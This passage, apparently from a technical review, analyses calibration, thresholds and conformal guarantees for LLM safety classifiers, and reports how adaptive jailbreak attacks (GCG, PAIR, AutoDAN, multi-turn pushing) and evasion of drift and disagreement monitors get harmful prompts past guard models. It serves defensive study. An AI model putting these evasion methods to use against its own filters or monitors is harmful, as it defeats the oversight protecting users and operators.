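The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups prompts into score ranges, called bins, and averages the gap between score and frequency:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |share harmful in bin *m* − average score in bin *m*|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of prompts in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose a predictor gives 100 prompts a score of 0.9, and 70 of them are harmful. It gives another 100 a score of 0.1, and 20 of those are harmful. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ECE is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.15.

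Many papers instead measure confidence in the chosen label, which is 0.9 for both groups here. The two versions agree in this example but can differ in others because errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.

A low ECE doesn't make a predictor useful. In the example, 90 of the 200 prompts are harmful, so a predictor that gave every prompt a score of 0.45 would have an ECE of zero, but any threshold would block either all the prompts or none of them.

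With calibrated scores, an operator can calculate the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Suppose a miss costs *λ* times as much as a false alarm. If a prompt is harmful with probability *p*, blocking it costs 1 − *p* on average and passing it costs *λp*. Blocking is cheaper when

*p* > 1 / (1 + *λ*).

For *λ* = 5, the threshold is about 0.17, so an operator who trusts the scores in the example would pass the prompts scored 0.1. The 20 harmful prompts among them would result in a loss of 100 units, whereas blocking the whole group would result in a loss of 80.

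Calibration also depends on how common harmful prompts are. On a test set where half the prompts are harmful, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds that a prompt is harmful are 9 to 1. If only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the prompts are otherwise of the same kind, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability below 1%. An operator who calibrates on a balanced test set must correct for this before applying the cost formula to real traffic.

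### Temperature scaling

Most of the predictors in these studies are overconfident, which means their scores are too close to 0 or 1. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the logit *z* by a constant *T* before the sigmoid:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

A value of *T* above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on labelled prompts kept out of training.

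In the example, the best value is *T* = 2, which changes 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.1 to 0.25. The ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.05. It doesn't reach zero because both scores are still 0.05 too high, and changing the temperature moves both towards 0.5 or both away from it, so it can't lower both.

Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps the prompts in the same order, so a predictor that ranks a jailbreak below a harmless question will still do so. If the divisor is 2, a threshold of 0.9 on the old scale blocks the same prompts as a threshold of 0.75 on the new one. Scaling therefore doesn't change which combinations of miss rate and false-positive rate are available.

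A threshold of 0.5 blocks the same prompts before and after scaling, but any other threshold has to be adjusted to keep blocking the same prompts. In the example, an operator who kept a threshold of 0.8 would go from missing 20 of the 90 harmful prompts to missing all of them. With more than two labels, scaling keeps each prompt's most likely label but can change how prompts rank by score.

### Guard models under jailbreaks

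In an early study, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found that calibration deteriorated under attack. For the six guards that could judge prompts, average expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary prompt sets ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the first Llama Guard. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their judgments with more than 90% confidence.

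The evaluation then used HarmBench prompts produced by several jailbreak methods, together with the responses. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after temperature scaling, with averages over all six guards.

| Guard model | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.693 → 0.656 | 0.308 → 0.301 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.596 → 0.576 | 0.244 → 0.137 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.462 → 0.445 | 0.208 → 0.088 |
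| Aegis Guard, defensive | 0.404 → 0.408 | 0.215 → 0.218 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 0.544 → 0.519 | 0.121 → 0.167 |
| WildGuard | 0.349 → 0.343 | 0.131 → 0.104 |
| Average | 0.508 → 0.491 | 0.205 → 0.169 |

Every guard was worse calibrated on the prompts than on the responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak changes the wording of a prompt more than it changes the answer. Temperature scaling barely improved calibration on the prompts. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on XSTest, whose prompts contain no jailbreaks, and temperature scaling can't turn a confident "safe" into "unsafe".

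A guard can have a high ECE and still catch most attacks. WildGuard's ECE on these prompts was 0.349, but its F1 was 0.928, so it misjudged at most about 13% of them. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the error rate. If both published figures are right, at least 0.21 of the ECE must come from underconfidence, where WildGuard's accuracy was higher than its confidence.

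Contextual calibration, which needs no labelled prompts, lowered the average ECE on the jailbreak prompts further, to 0.439. It measures the guard's bias on a blank input and divides that bias out of every later score. For a two-label guard, this is equivalent to subtracting a constant from the logit, which has the same effect on decisions as moving the threshold.

The correction can move the decision threshold a long way. Llama Guard 2 rated a blank input 98.9% safe, so after the correction it flags any prompt it had scored above about 0.011 for harm. This lowered its expected calibration error from 0.596 to 0.350 on a set of jailbreaks, but raised it from 0.137 to 0.394 on the OpenAI Moderation set, where most prompts are safe.

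### Calibration and the direction of errors

General language models used as moderators are also overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six of them on seven public datasets, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. (Yibo Hu did not work on the barrier function.) The table gives the fitted temperature, the ECE on items not used to fit it, and the average error rates.

| Model | Temperature | ECE before → after | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
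|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 → 0.038 | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 → 0.037 | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 → 0.051 | 15.1% | 26.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 → 0.035 | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 → 0.048 | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 → 0.118 | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Temperature scaling, with one temperature per model, cut the ECE to between a third and a sixth of its original value. The error rates stayed the same because the threshold was 0.5. OLMo-2-7B tied for the lowest ECE before scaling but has by far the highest miss rate, so choosing a moderator by its ECE could be a serious mistake.

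The errors also vary greatly between datasets. Each cell below gives the false-positive rate followed by the miss rate.

| Dataset | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (questions with answers) | 36% / 13% | 30% / 32% | 7% / 94% | 66% / 13% |
| XSTest (prompts) | 34% / 0% | 21% / 0% | 9% / 16% | 97% / 0% |
| Ethics (everyday actions) | 25% / 6% | 12% / 47% | 3% / 79% | 100% / 0% |
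| WildGuard (prompts, some adversarial) | 25% / 12% | 12% / 27% | 6% / 31% | 68% / 21% |
| Aegis (prompts and conversations) | 30% / 6% | 15% / 30% | 41% / 21% | 83% / 3% |
| ToxiChat (dialogue) | 7% / 13% | 4% / 19% | 2% / 66% | 86% / 16% |
| ToxiGen (statements about groups) | 33% / 2% | 12% / 28% | 1% / 72% | 94% / 1% |

Some of these differences come from how the question was phrased. The models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo-2-7B's miss rate on the Ethics set fell from 80% to 2%, but its false-positive rate rose from 3% to 73%. A temperature or threshold fitted with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

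The dedicated guards in *Safety-Flag* raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but some missed many more harmful items. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.8% of benign items and missed 34.5% of harmful ones. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, flagged 3.8% and missed 50.2%. WildGuard was more balanced, flagging 13.1% and missing 10.9%, although its training data overlapped with one of the test sets.

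An operator can also send uncertain cases to a person. Gemma-2-9B's error rate was 17.3% on all items but 8.4% on the half it was most confident about. OLMo-2-7B improved less, from 32.2% to 24.7%, because its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. Scaling can't fix this because it doesn't change which items are in the more confident half.

To compare moderators for a particular use, Hu combines the two error rates with the base rate *r* and the relative cost of a miss:

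cost = (1 − *r*) × false-positive rate + *rλ* × miss rate

If misses and false alarms are weighted equally, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest average loss of the six moderators when at most 5% of items are harmful. Using no moderator, which the comparison leaves out, would give an even lower loss. At a base rate of 5%, the average loss per item is 0.12 with OLMo-2-7B and 0.05 if everything is passed. OLMo-2-7B is then worth using only if a miss is weighted more than about four times as heavily as a false alarm.

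### A score for what the model will do

A calibrated score can still measure something other than what the operator needs. A "harmful" label usually describes the text of the prompt, but the operator may want to know how likely a particular model is to give a harmful answer. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard to estimate that likelihood.

A language model writes the first few tokens of an answer, then continues 16 times from that point. A classifier labels each finished answer safe or unsafe. If 12 of the 16 are unsafe, the training target is 12/16 = 0.75, which replaces the binary label in the usual cross-entropy loss. With 16 samples, the target for a true risk of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.125, but such errors tend to average out over many prompts.

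ProbGuard reads the prompt and the language model's probabilities for its first few output tokens. Because the model has to start answering, ProbGuard is not a pure query filter. It doesn't need the model's internal activations, so the same guard can work with different models.

After ten tokens, ProbGuard's ECE ranged from 0.007 to 0.099 across three language models and three prompt sets. With Qwen3-8B and the PKU prompts, its ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the next-best method. According to the abstract, ProbGuard had the best calibration in all nine combinations of model and prompt set, but another method, ShieldHead, had a slightly lower ECE in one of them (0.094 compared with 0.099).

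The comparison favours ProbGuard because most of the other systems were built to classify text rather than to predict how often a model's answers will be unsafe. The test targets also come from the same kind of sampling as the training targets. A low ECE therefore means that ProbGuard predicts the sampled judgments well, and any systematic mistakes by the judge would carry over to its predictions.

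With ProbGuard, six published jailbreak methods succeeded against Qwen3-8B in 0.8% of cases on AdvBench and 0.7% on HarmBench, down from 53.8% and 37.8%. Huang and colleagues set each guard's threshold to maximize F1 on held-out prompts but did not report false-positive rates with these results. They also did not adapt the attacks to ProbGuard, so its calibration under an adaptive attack is unknown.

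### The margin in the barrier function

The barrier function's score *h* is not a probability. The filter blocks a query if *h* is at or above −*η*, so raising the margin *η* lowers the threshold. Hu and colleagues tested a range of margins on two small models. Their results for Llama-3-8B follow, with a dash where they published no measurement.

| Margin *η* | ActorAttack success | MMLU score | Over-refusal on XSTest | Over-refusal on PHTest |
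|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5% | 66.0 | 7.8% | 27% |
| 0 | 12.0% | 63.8 | 8.7% | – |
| 0.0001 | 7.5% | – | 8.7% | 31% |
| 0.0002 | 7.5% | 62.8 | – | – |
| 0.0004 | 5.5% | 60.0 | – | – |
| 0.0005 | 5.5% | – | 9.6% | 32% |
| 0.0006 | 4.0% | 55.8 | – | – |
| 0.0008 | 4.0% | 51.2 | – | – |
| 0.001 | 4.0% | 46.7 | 9.6% | 35% |
| 0.005 | 2.5% | – | 11.7% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 2.0% | – | 13.0% | 40% |
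| 0.05 | 0.0% | – | 24.3% | 47% |

They recommend *η* = 0.0005, half the margin used for their main results. Above about 0.0006, the MMLU score keeps falling while the attack success rate hardly changes. They did not measure MMLU at 0.0005, but the score is probably about 58, judging by the results at neighbouring values. Since a blocked answer counts as wrong, the filter would block about 12% of the questions that Llama-3-8B would otherwise get right, and about the same share for Phi-4. That rate is high for a chat assistant, though it is less than half the rate at 0.001.

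An operator who tuned the margin on XSTest alone would hardly notice this drawback. The small differences in over-refusal on XSTest are also uncertain, because another published table gives the rate at *η* = 0 as 10.4% instead of 8.7%.

The recommended margin of *η* = 0.0005 is based on ActorAttack, which the filter handles best. The attack's success rates of 5.5% and 4.0% differ by only three of the 200 attack goals. On GPT-4o, Crescendo succeeded 48.5% of the time at *η* = 0, 48.0% at 0.0001 and 26.0% at 0.001. Opposite-day succeeded 64.5%, 68.0% and 32.5% of the time at the same margins. Neither attack has a published result at 0.0005, so an operator can't tell how much protection against them they would lose by using the recommended margin.

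These tiny changes matter because many scores lie within 0.001 of the boundary, as in the smuggling conversation. On MMLU, about a quarter of the questions that Llama-3-8B can answer correctly score between −0.001 and 0.

The training losses may be the reason, since the heavily weighted invariance loss penalises only positive scores and so may leave many scores just below zero. Whatever the cause, small changes to the embedding model or the data could move many queries across the boundary, and an operator would need to choose the margin again after any such change.

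### A threshold with a guaranteed miss rate

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold from held-out data and guarantees an error rate without requiring calibrated scores. Hu and colleagues suggest using it in future to set *η*. For example, an operator with 999 harmful prompts not used in training would score them, sort the scores and block every new prompt that scores at or above the 50th-lowest score.

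To see why this works, suppose we add one new harmful prompt to the 999 held-out ones. If it is exchangeable with them, meaning that every order of the 1,000 prompts is equally likely, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, counting from the lowest score. The filter misses it only if it scores below the 50th-lowest held-out score, which puts its rank between 1 and 50. The probability of a miss is therefore 50/1,000, or 5%. Ties can only lower this probability, because the filter blocks a score equal to the threshold.

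For *n* held-out prompts and a target miss rate *a*, the operator uses the *k*th lowest score, where

*k* = *a*(*n* + 1), rounded down.

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it holds even for a badly calibrated predictor. Temperature scaling changes the threshold's value but not which prompts the filter blocks.

The 5% miss rate is an average over possible sets of held-out prompts. Across sets of 999 prompts, the true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so it will usually lie between 3.6% and 6.4%. With only 99 prompts, the standard deviation is 2.2 points.

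The miss rate is also an average over kinds of harm. If a tenth of the harmful prompts concern weapons, the filter could miss half of those and nothing else, and the overall miss rate would still be 5%. An operator who needs to limit the miss rate for weapons requests has to set a threshold using held-out weapons requests.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms. To limit them, the operator could set a second threshold at the fifth-highest score among 999 benign prompts and block only scores above it, which keeps the average false-positive rate to 0.5%. But if harmful and benign scores overlap too much, no single threshold can meet both targets, and the operator would need a better predictor.

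### Why an attacker breaks the guarantee

If the filter blocks a harmful prompt, the attacker can try other versions until one scores low enough to get through. Because the attacker selected that version for its low score, it is not exchangeable with held-out prompts that nobody selected in this way.

An attacker can get past the filter simply by trying many versions of a prompt, because the 5% limit applies to each prompt rather than to each attacker. If each version had an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and with 60 versions it would be 95%. An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can raise the chance of each new one, and then the limit no longer holds even for single prompts.

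Adding known jailbreaks to the held-out set helps only while new attacks resemble them. The operator can set a new threshold after each change in attacks, but first has to notice the change and collect labelled examples.

### Detecting a shift and correcting for it

In the single-author preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested an automated monitor that raises an alarm when the distribution of a classifier's scores changes. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier reference set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest difference, over all possible scores *s*, between the two sets' fractions of scores at or below *s*.

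Each of 800 simulated runs began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or jailbreaks. The monitor detected the change in 86.8% of runs, without a false alarm on a matching stream that did not change. With a window of 100 prompts, detection took about 40 prompts on average. This is an easy version of the task, because the earlier prompts were all harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. An alarm showed only that the scores had changed, which does not mean the classifier had become less accurate.

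A patient attacker could avoid such an alarm by hiding a few attacks in heavy traffic, because one prompt among 100 can change the statistic by at most 0.01. False alarms were also 5.4 times as frequent on mixed traffic like that of a real service, unless Leong reset the alarm level using similar traffic.

After an alarm, the system tried to repair the conformal threshold by reweighting the old prompts. In theory, each old prompt should get the weight

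*w*(*x*) = probability of *x* in the new traffic / probability of *x* in the old traffic.

Giving more weight to old prompts that resemble the new traffic restores the guarantee if the weights are accurate and only the mix of prompts has changed, not which prompts count as harmful.

Leong estimated the weights by training a small classifier to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings. For three of the four safety classifiers, it separated the two groups perfectly, so every old prompt looked extremely unlikely to appear in the new traffic and received the minimum allowed weight, 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the reweighted threshold carried no information about the new traffic, and the system gave no error message.

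Reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers partly fixed this. Coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is among those the system has not ruled out. For one kind of change, the appearance of published jailbreaks, the reduction raised coverage by 33 percentage points with Llama Guard and 20.5 with ShieldGemma. Leong did not remeasure coverage for the other four kinds of change.

These gains do not show that the guarantee holds again. The old prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, a change the theory does not cover. The implementation also departs from the theory in other ways, which the preprint lists. Weighting cannot help with an entirely new kind of attack, because none of the old prompts resemble it.

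### Scores that are not scores

A more basic failure happens when the system reads a score that the monitor never produced. Some monitors are reasoning models, which write hidden reasoning before they answer. If the operator limits output tokens to save time, the reasoning can use them all up and leave the answer empty. In Leong's tests, the software that read the answers gave empty ones a default score.

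OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed to return a valid score for any of 100 prompts when limited to 16 tokens. o3 returned valid scores for about half the benign prompts at a limit of 46 tokens, but needed a limit of 117 to do the same for harmful prompts with an adversarial suffix. At limits between these values, the monitor would therefore fail more often on attacks than on ordinary traffic. An operator who tested it only with simple benign prompts could miss the problem.

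The comparison does not show whether the harmful content, the greater length or the suffix caused the difference, and it covers only o3. The preprint also replaces an earlier estimate of 154 tokens, one of 19 corrections to the previous version, and nobody has yet reported repeating the measurement. (It includes separate experiments on using a second classifier to catch attacks aimed at the first.)

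Whatever the exact number, Leong recommends treating an empty answer as a monitor failure, never as a sign that the prompt is safe. The operator can then retry with a higher limit or send the prompt to another check. Calibration can't correct the default score, because every prompt the monitor failed to judge would get the same one.

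## How often do predictors miss harmful queries when the attacker adapts?

In published tests, attackers who optimise against a predictor get about half or more of their harmful queries past it. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran adaptive attacks on other published defences. Miss rates depend heavily on how each test was set up, and most of the tests are small.

### What a test has to state

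A miss rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew, how many attempts they had, how often the predictor flagged benign queries at the same threshold, and how many harmful queries the test included.

The attacker's knowledge may range from just the system's answers to the predictor's weights and threshold. An attack that adapts to the chatbot's answers but not to the predictor is still static.

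The number of attempts matters because, as with a conformal threshold, small chances add up. With an independent 1% chance per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 1% could also mean that one harmful goal in 100 always succeeds and the other 99 never do. Making 100 attempts at each goal would then still succeed for only 1% of the goals. The single-attempt rate can be the same whether or not attempts are independent, so a test should report how success grows with the number of attempts.

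Attempts also differ in how much computation they use, so Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) plot attack success against computation in *Risk Under Pressure*. They attacked language models directly, without a separate predictor. On Qwen2.5-7B, an attack based on fixed templates needed an average of 23 trillion operations per goal to reach a 50% success rate. GCG, a program that searches for a string of tokens to append to a prompt, needed 400 trillion. Each step of GCG evaluates 128 candidate strings, although a count of queries treats it as a single step. After ten steps, the template attack had succeeded for 94% of the goals and GCG for 73%, so a developer who tested only with GCG would have overestimated the model's resistance.

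The false-positive rate matters because a predictor can avoid missing any harmful queries by flagging every query. Two predictors' miss rates are comparable only if both flag about the same share of the same benign queries.

Many studies report only the attack success rate, which usually understates the misses. If a predictor misses 20% of harmful queries and the language model answers 30% of those, the attack success rate is

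0.20 × 0.30 = 6%.

If the language model answered 90% of the harmful queries that the predictor missed, the same predictor would have an attack success rate of 18%. An operator who changes the language model therefore can't rely on the old attack success rate, even if the predictor stays the same.

A predictor that misses nothing in a test can still have a nonzero miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. No misses in 50 trials is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to 6%, and no misses in 1,000 trials with a rate of up to 0.3%. Leong gives slightly higher limits of 7.1% and 0.37% for these sample sizes, because two-sided intervals leave only a 2.5% chance at the upper end. All these limits apply only to attacks like those in the test,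 and a better attack can succeed much more often.

### An informed attack on five predictors

In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked five predictors with the same budget. One was their own method, LADE, which uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible first tokens of its answer. These probabilities contain more information than the most likely token alone, because two prompts may both make "I" the most likely first token but differ in the probabilities of hundreds of other tokens.

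To choose which tokens to use, Lee and colleagues compute each token's average probability after harmful prompts, *μ*(harm), and after benign ones, *μ*(benign). They keep the 500 tokens with the largest difference,

*Δ*(*v*) = |*μ*(harm, *v*) − *μ*(benign, *v*)|.

LADE represents a new prompt by the probabilities of these 500 tokens, rescaled to add up to 1. It then calculates the average distance *d* from this vector to the five nearest vectors in a reference set of known harmful prompts. If *d* is at or below the threshold, LADE blocks the prompt. The threshold encloses about 90% of the reference prompts, so LADE will miss some harmful prompts by design. It needs one pass through the language model but no separate guard model, and took 34 milliseconds per prompt.

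The test compared static and adaptive attacks on 50 harmful prompts, with Llama-3-8B as the language model. In the static attack, GCG searched for a 20-token string that would make the model begin a harmful answer. In the adaptive attack, the string also had to get the prompt past the predictor. The attacker knew every part of LADE, including its tokens, reference prompts and threshold, and had 200 search steps for each prompt. The table gives the miss rates.

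| Predictor | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | 38.7% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 98% |
| WildGuard | 0.3% | 78% |
| LADE | 0% | 52% |

An operator could not have chosen between Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and LADE from the static results. Under the adaptive attack, LADE missed 26 of the 50 prompts and WildGuard missed 39. With so few prompts, LADE's true miss rate against this attack could be anywhere from about 38% to 65%, but its advantage over WildGuard is probably not due to chance.

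The comparison does not use matched false-positive rates. In Lee and colleagues' other tests, WildGuard flagged 4% of the MMLU questions and LADE flagged none. On XSTest, LADE flagged 6.8% of the harmless questions and WildGuard 0.8%, even though LADE's tokens had been chosen using XSTest.

Lee and colleagues attribute LADE's advantage to its use of the language model's own output. To evade LADE, an attacker has to change the first-token probabilities and still get a harmful answer from the same model. A guard model is separate from the language model, so the attacker can pursue the two goals more independently. This explanation is plausible, but the adaptive results include only how many prompts each predictor missed, not how many of those prompts got harmful answers. If the strings that fool LADE also prevent harmful answers, the attack success rate would be well below 52%.

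The number of prompts a predictor misses can be much larger than the number of harmful answers, even for plain requests. LADE missed about 20 of the 520 requests in AdvBench (3.8%), but Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to only 4 (0.8%). Another published table by Lee and colleagues probably counts every miss as a harmful answer. For PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the prompt, it lists 11 harmful answers with LADE and only 5 without any defence, although a filter that only blocks prompts should not increase the number of harmful answers. LADE also missed 11 of the 50 PAIR prompts, and the table's figures for the other four attacks on this model equal LADE's misses too.

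### Training on the attacks that got through

Developers can respond to successful attacks by adding them to the training data. In adversarial training, the developer looks for the network weights *θ* that minimise

Σ max *L*(*θ*, *x*′, *y*),

where *y* is the label of a prompt *x*, *L* is the usual loss, and the maximum runs over every version *x*′ that an attacker could make of *x*. Nobody can search all those versions, so in practice an attack program supplies some difficult ones. The network then learns to resist that program, and the developer has to attack it again to find out what else gets through.

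Leong's experiments suggest that training on jailbreak templates can give a classifier only narrow protection. The experiments attacked DeBERTa, a small text encoder trained on WildGuardMix, whose prompts include such templates. Template-based attacks changed the classifier's verdict from unsafe to safe in only 1% of cases. A language model that paraphrased harmful prompts and received the classifier's score after each attempt succeeded for one prompt in 30, but GCG succeeded for 47 of 100.

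Lee and colleagues also tried a version of the same idea without retraining. They collected prompts that had evaded LADE, all made by another automated attack called AutoDAN, and added them as a second reference set. LADE then blocked any prompt close to either set. On held-out AutoDAN prompts, the miss rate fell from 58.0% to 6.5%. The false-positive rate rose from 2.2% to 5.4%, which would mean about 32,000 more false alarms on the hypothetical day with a million queries.

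A new, stronger adaptive attack on Llama-3-8B raised the updated LADE's miss rate from 4% to 52%. The original LADE missed 76% under the same attack, so the second reference set cut misses by about a third, far less than the test without a new attack suggested.

The original LADE missed 52% of prompts in the first adaptive test and 76% in this one, and only the attack had changed. The miss rate measured in an adaptive test is therefore a minimum, since someone may later find a better attack.

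Additional training can also make a model more vulnerable to attacks that the training was not designed to stop. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Within ten steps, the PAIR attack's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, but the GCG attack's rose from 36% to 67%. The study compared language models rather than safety predictors, but the same problem could affect a predictor, so developers should repeat the full set of attacks after each update.

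### The adaptive test of the barrier function

Hu and colleagues published one adaptive test of their neural barrier function, with a weak attacker. They used the Crescendo attack on GPT-3.5 with a margin of *η* = 0. At each turn, the attack program wrote three candidate queries and sent the one with the highest score *h*. This selection raised the attack success rate from 43.0% to 43.5% with the filter and from 56.0% to 56.5% without it.

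With 200 attack goals, each of these increases is one extra success. In a sample of this size, chance alone could easily move a 43% success rate by up to 7 percentage points, so the test could have missed a real increase of several points.

A bigger problem is that the program sent the candidate query that the filter was most likely to block, because Hu and colleagues' theory defines the worst query as the one with the highest score. Someone trying to evade the filter would choose the query least likely to be blocked, so the test gives little information about evasion.

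A stronger attacker would probably do better. Many of the filter's scores are close to zero, so a slight rewording may change a decision. Hu and colleagues also expect that more advanced attacks could exploit the barrier function. They attribute the small increase to the predictor recognising safe queries better than unsafe ones.

The test was not repeated at *η* = 0.001, the margin used for the main results, or with the newer language models, so the barrier function's miss rate under a serious adaptive attack is unknown.

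### A second classifier

Another defence compares the scores of two classifiers and raises an alarm when they disagree. An attacker who optimises a prompt against the first classifier may lower its score without affecting the second's. Leong's test used the DeBERTa classifier as the first. After the GCG attack, 49 of the 100 prompts scored below DeBERTa's threshold of 0.5, including two that were below it before the attack.

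The system used Llama Guard 3 as its second classifier and raised an alarm when the two classifiers' scores differed by more than they did on 95% of clean inputs, which implies about 5% false alarms. It flagged 37 of the 49 evasions (75.5%, with a 95% interval of 62% to 85%). When Leong appended random tokens instead of optimised ones, it flagged only 6 of 49, so the alarm responds mainly to the optimised strings rather than to any meaningless text.

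A small classifier called Text-Moderation caught 46 of the 49 evasions, more than Llama Guard did. Together they caught 48, but an alarm from either one counted, so the combined false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%. Leong did not adjust the thresholds to bring it back to 5%.

A general language model can also be the second classifier. GPT-4o-mini gave a harm score of at least 0.5 to 41 of the 49 evasions and to only 0.7% of 1,000 benign prompts. When Leong translated the evasions into Spanish, GPT-4o-mini caught 31 of the 49. Its scores seem to depend on the request rather than the optimised string, since removing the string left the average score almost unchanged.

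In all these tests, the attacker optimised against the first classifier and ignored the second. Leong also tested an attacker who had the weights of both and tried to lower both scores. After this attack, both classifiers scored 11 of 20 prompts below 0.5, but some of these had scored below the threshold before the attack. Of the 13 prompts that both classifiers had first rated unsafe, the attack succeeded on 6, or 46%. With only 13 prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 71%.

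That result can't be combined with the 75.5%. The two classifiers in the test with an informed attacker were versions of the same larger DeBERTa model saved at different stages of training, so an attack on one probably transfers to the other more easily than to Llama Guard. But Leong also notes a flaw in how the attack program combined the two models' gradients, so a correct implementation might succeed more often. These experiments don't show how well a pair from different model families would resist an attacker who targets both.

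Another attacker tried to lower the first score while keeping the two scores close together, so that the disagreement alarm would stay silent. The attack program minimised

*f*₁ + *λ*(*f*₂ − *f*₁)²,

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the two scores and *λ* is the weight on the disagreement. Suppose the second classifier stays at *f*₂ = 1. Lowering *f*₁ helps the attacker at first, but once the gap exceeds 1/(2*λ*), the penalty grows faster than *f*₁ falls. With *λ* = 2, the attack gets stuck at a gap of 0.25, where *f*₁ is still 0.75 and the first classifier still flags the prompt.

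The first classifier still flagged 14 of 20 prompts after this attack, and the median gap for those prompts was 0.25, as predicted. On a second pair of saved models, it flagged only 3 of 10. Even the better result is poor evidence of security, because the attack's objective works against the attacker. An attacker who noticed this could use a different objective.

### Misses over the turns of a conversation

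Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, measured a classifier's misses over four-turn conversations about medical questions. Each conversation began with one of 466 requests for unsafe medical content. GPT-4o-mini then played a persistent user, choosing each new message in response to the chatbot's last answer. GPT-4o-mini did not see the classifier's verdicts, so the attack adapted to the chatbot but not to the classifier.

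The classifier was a language model instructed to choose between "benign" and five categories of harm, with the conversation so far as context.

| Turn | Harmful query missed | Harmful, but wrong category | Correct category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 3.7% | 95.5% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30.5% | 62.4% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 44.6% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 50.0% | 48.5% |

Accuracy fell by almost half, mainly because the classifier confused one kind of harm with another. This confusion would not affect a filter that blocks every harmful category. Such a filter would miss harmful queries most often at the second turn, when the user first pushed back. If misses at different turns were independent, about 12% of the conversations would contain at least one missed query, which is more than the miss rate at any single turn.

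Sheoran and Hao say they used GPT-4.1-mini as the classifier, which flagged 45 of 100 harmless questions from XSTest in a separate test. Missing only 1.5% of harmful queries is much less impressive with that false-positive rate. The study also had no harmless four-turn conversations, so the classifier may have flagged late turns just because the conversation was long or insistent.

It is unclear which classifier produced the table's results. In the separate test, GPT-4.1-mini missed 5.4% of the same opening requests and put about 88% in the right category. Claude Sonnet missed 0.86% and categorized about 95% correctly. These results are much closer to the first row of the table. If the table describes Claude Sonnet, the relevant false-positive rate is 16%.

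When Sheoran and Hao's classifier detected harm, their system added a warning to the user's message and passed it to the chatbot, GPT-4.1-mini, instead of blocking it. The share of unsafe answers at turn 4 fell from 78.8% to 26.6%, but this was still far higher than the 1.5% of queries that the classifier missed. The attack success rate here overstates how often the classifier missed harmful queries, because the chatbot could still answer a flagged query.

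The same attacker had very different results with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which, without any classifier, gave unsafe answers in 31.8% of conversations at turn 1 and only 4.1% at turn 4. If a filter missed a random 20% of the turn-4 queries, the attack success rate would be about 16% with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.8% with Claude.

Automated tests also need to check that the attacker's messages are attacks. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the attacker in the same study, it refused to write the next message in 53.9% of conversations at turn 4. The test program passed these refusals to the chatbot as if they were attacks, which made the chatbot look safer than it was.

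### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change of a stated kind can get a harmful query past it. Defenders therefore don't need to guess what an attacker will try, as long as the attacker makes only changes of that kind. A conformal threshold, by contrast, limits only the average miss rate for queries that resemble earlier ones.

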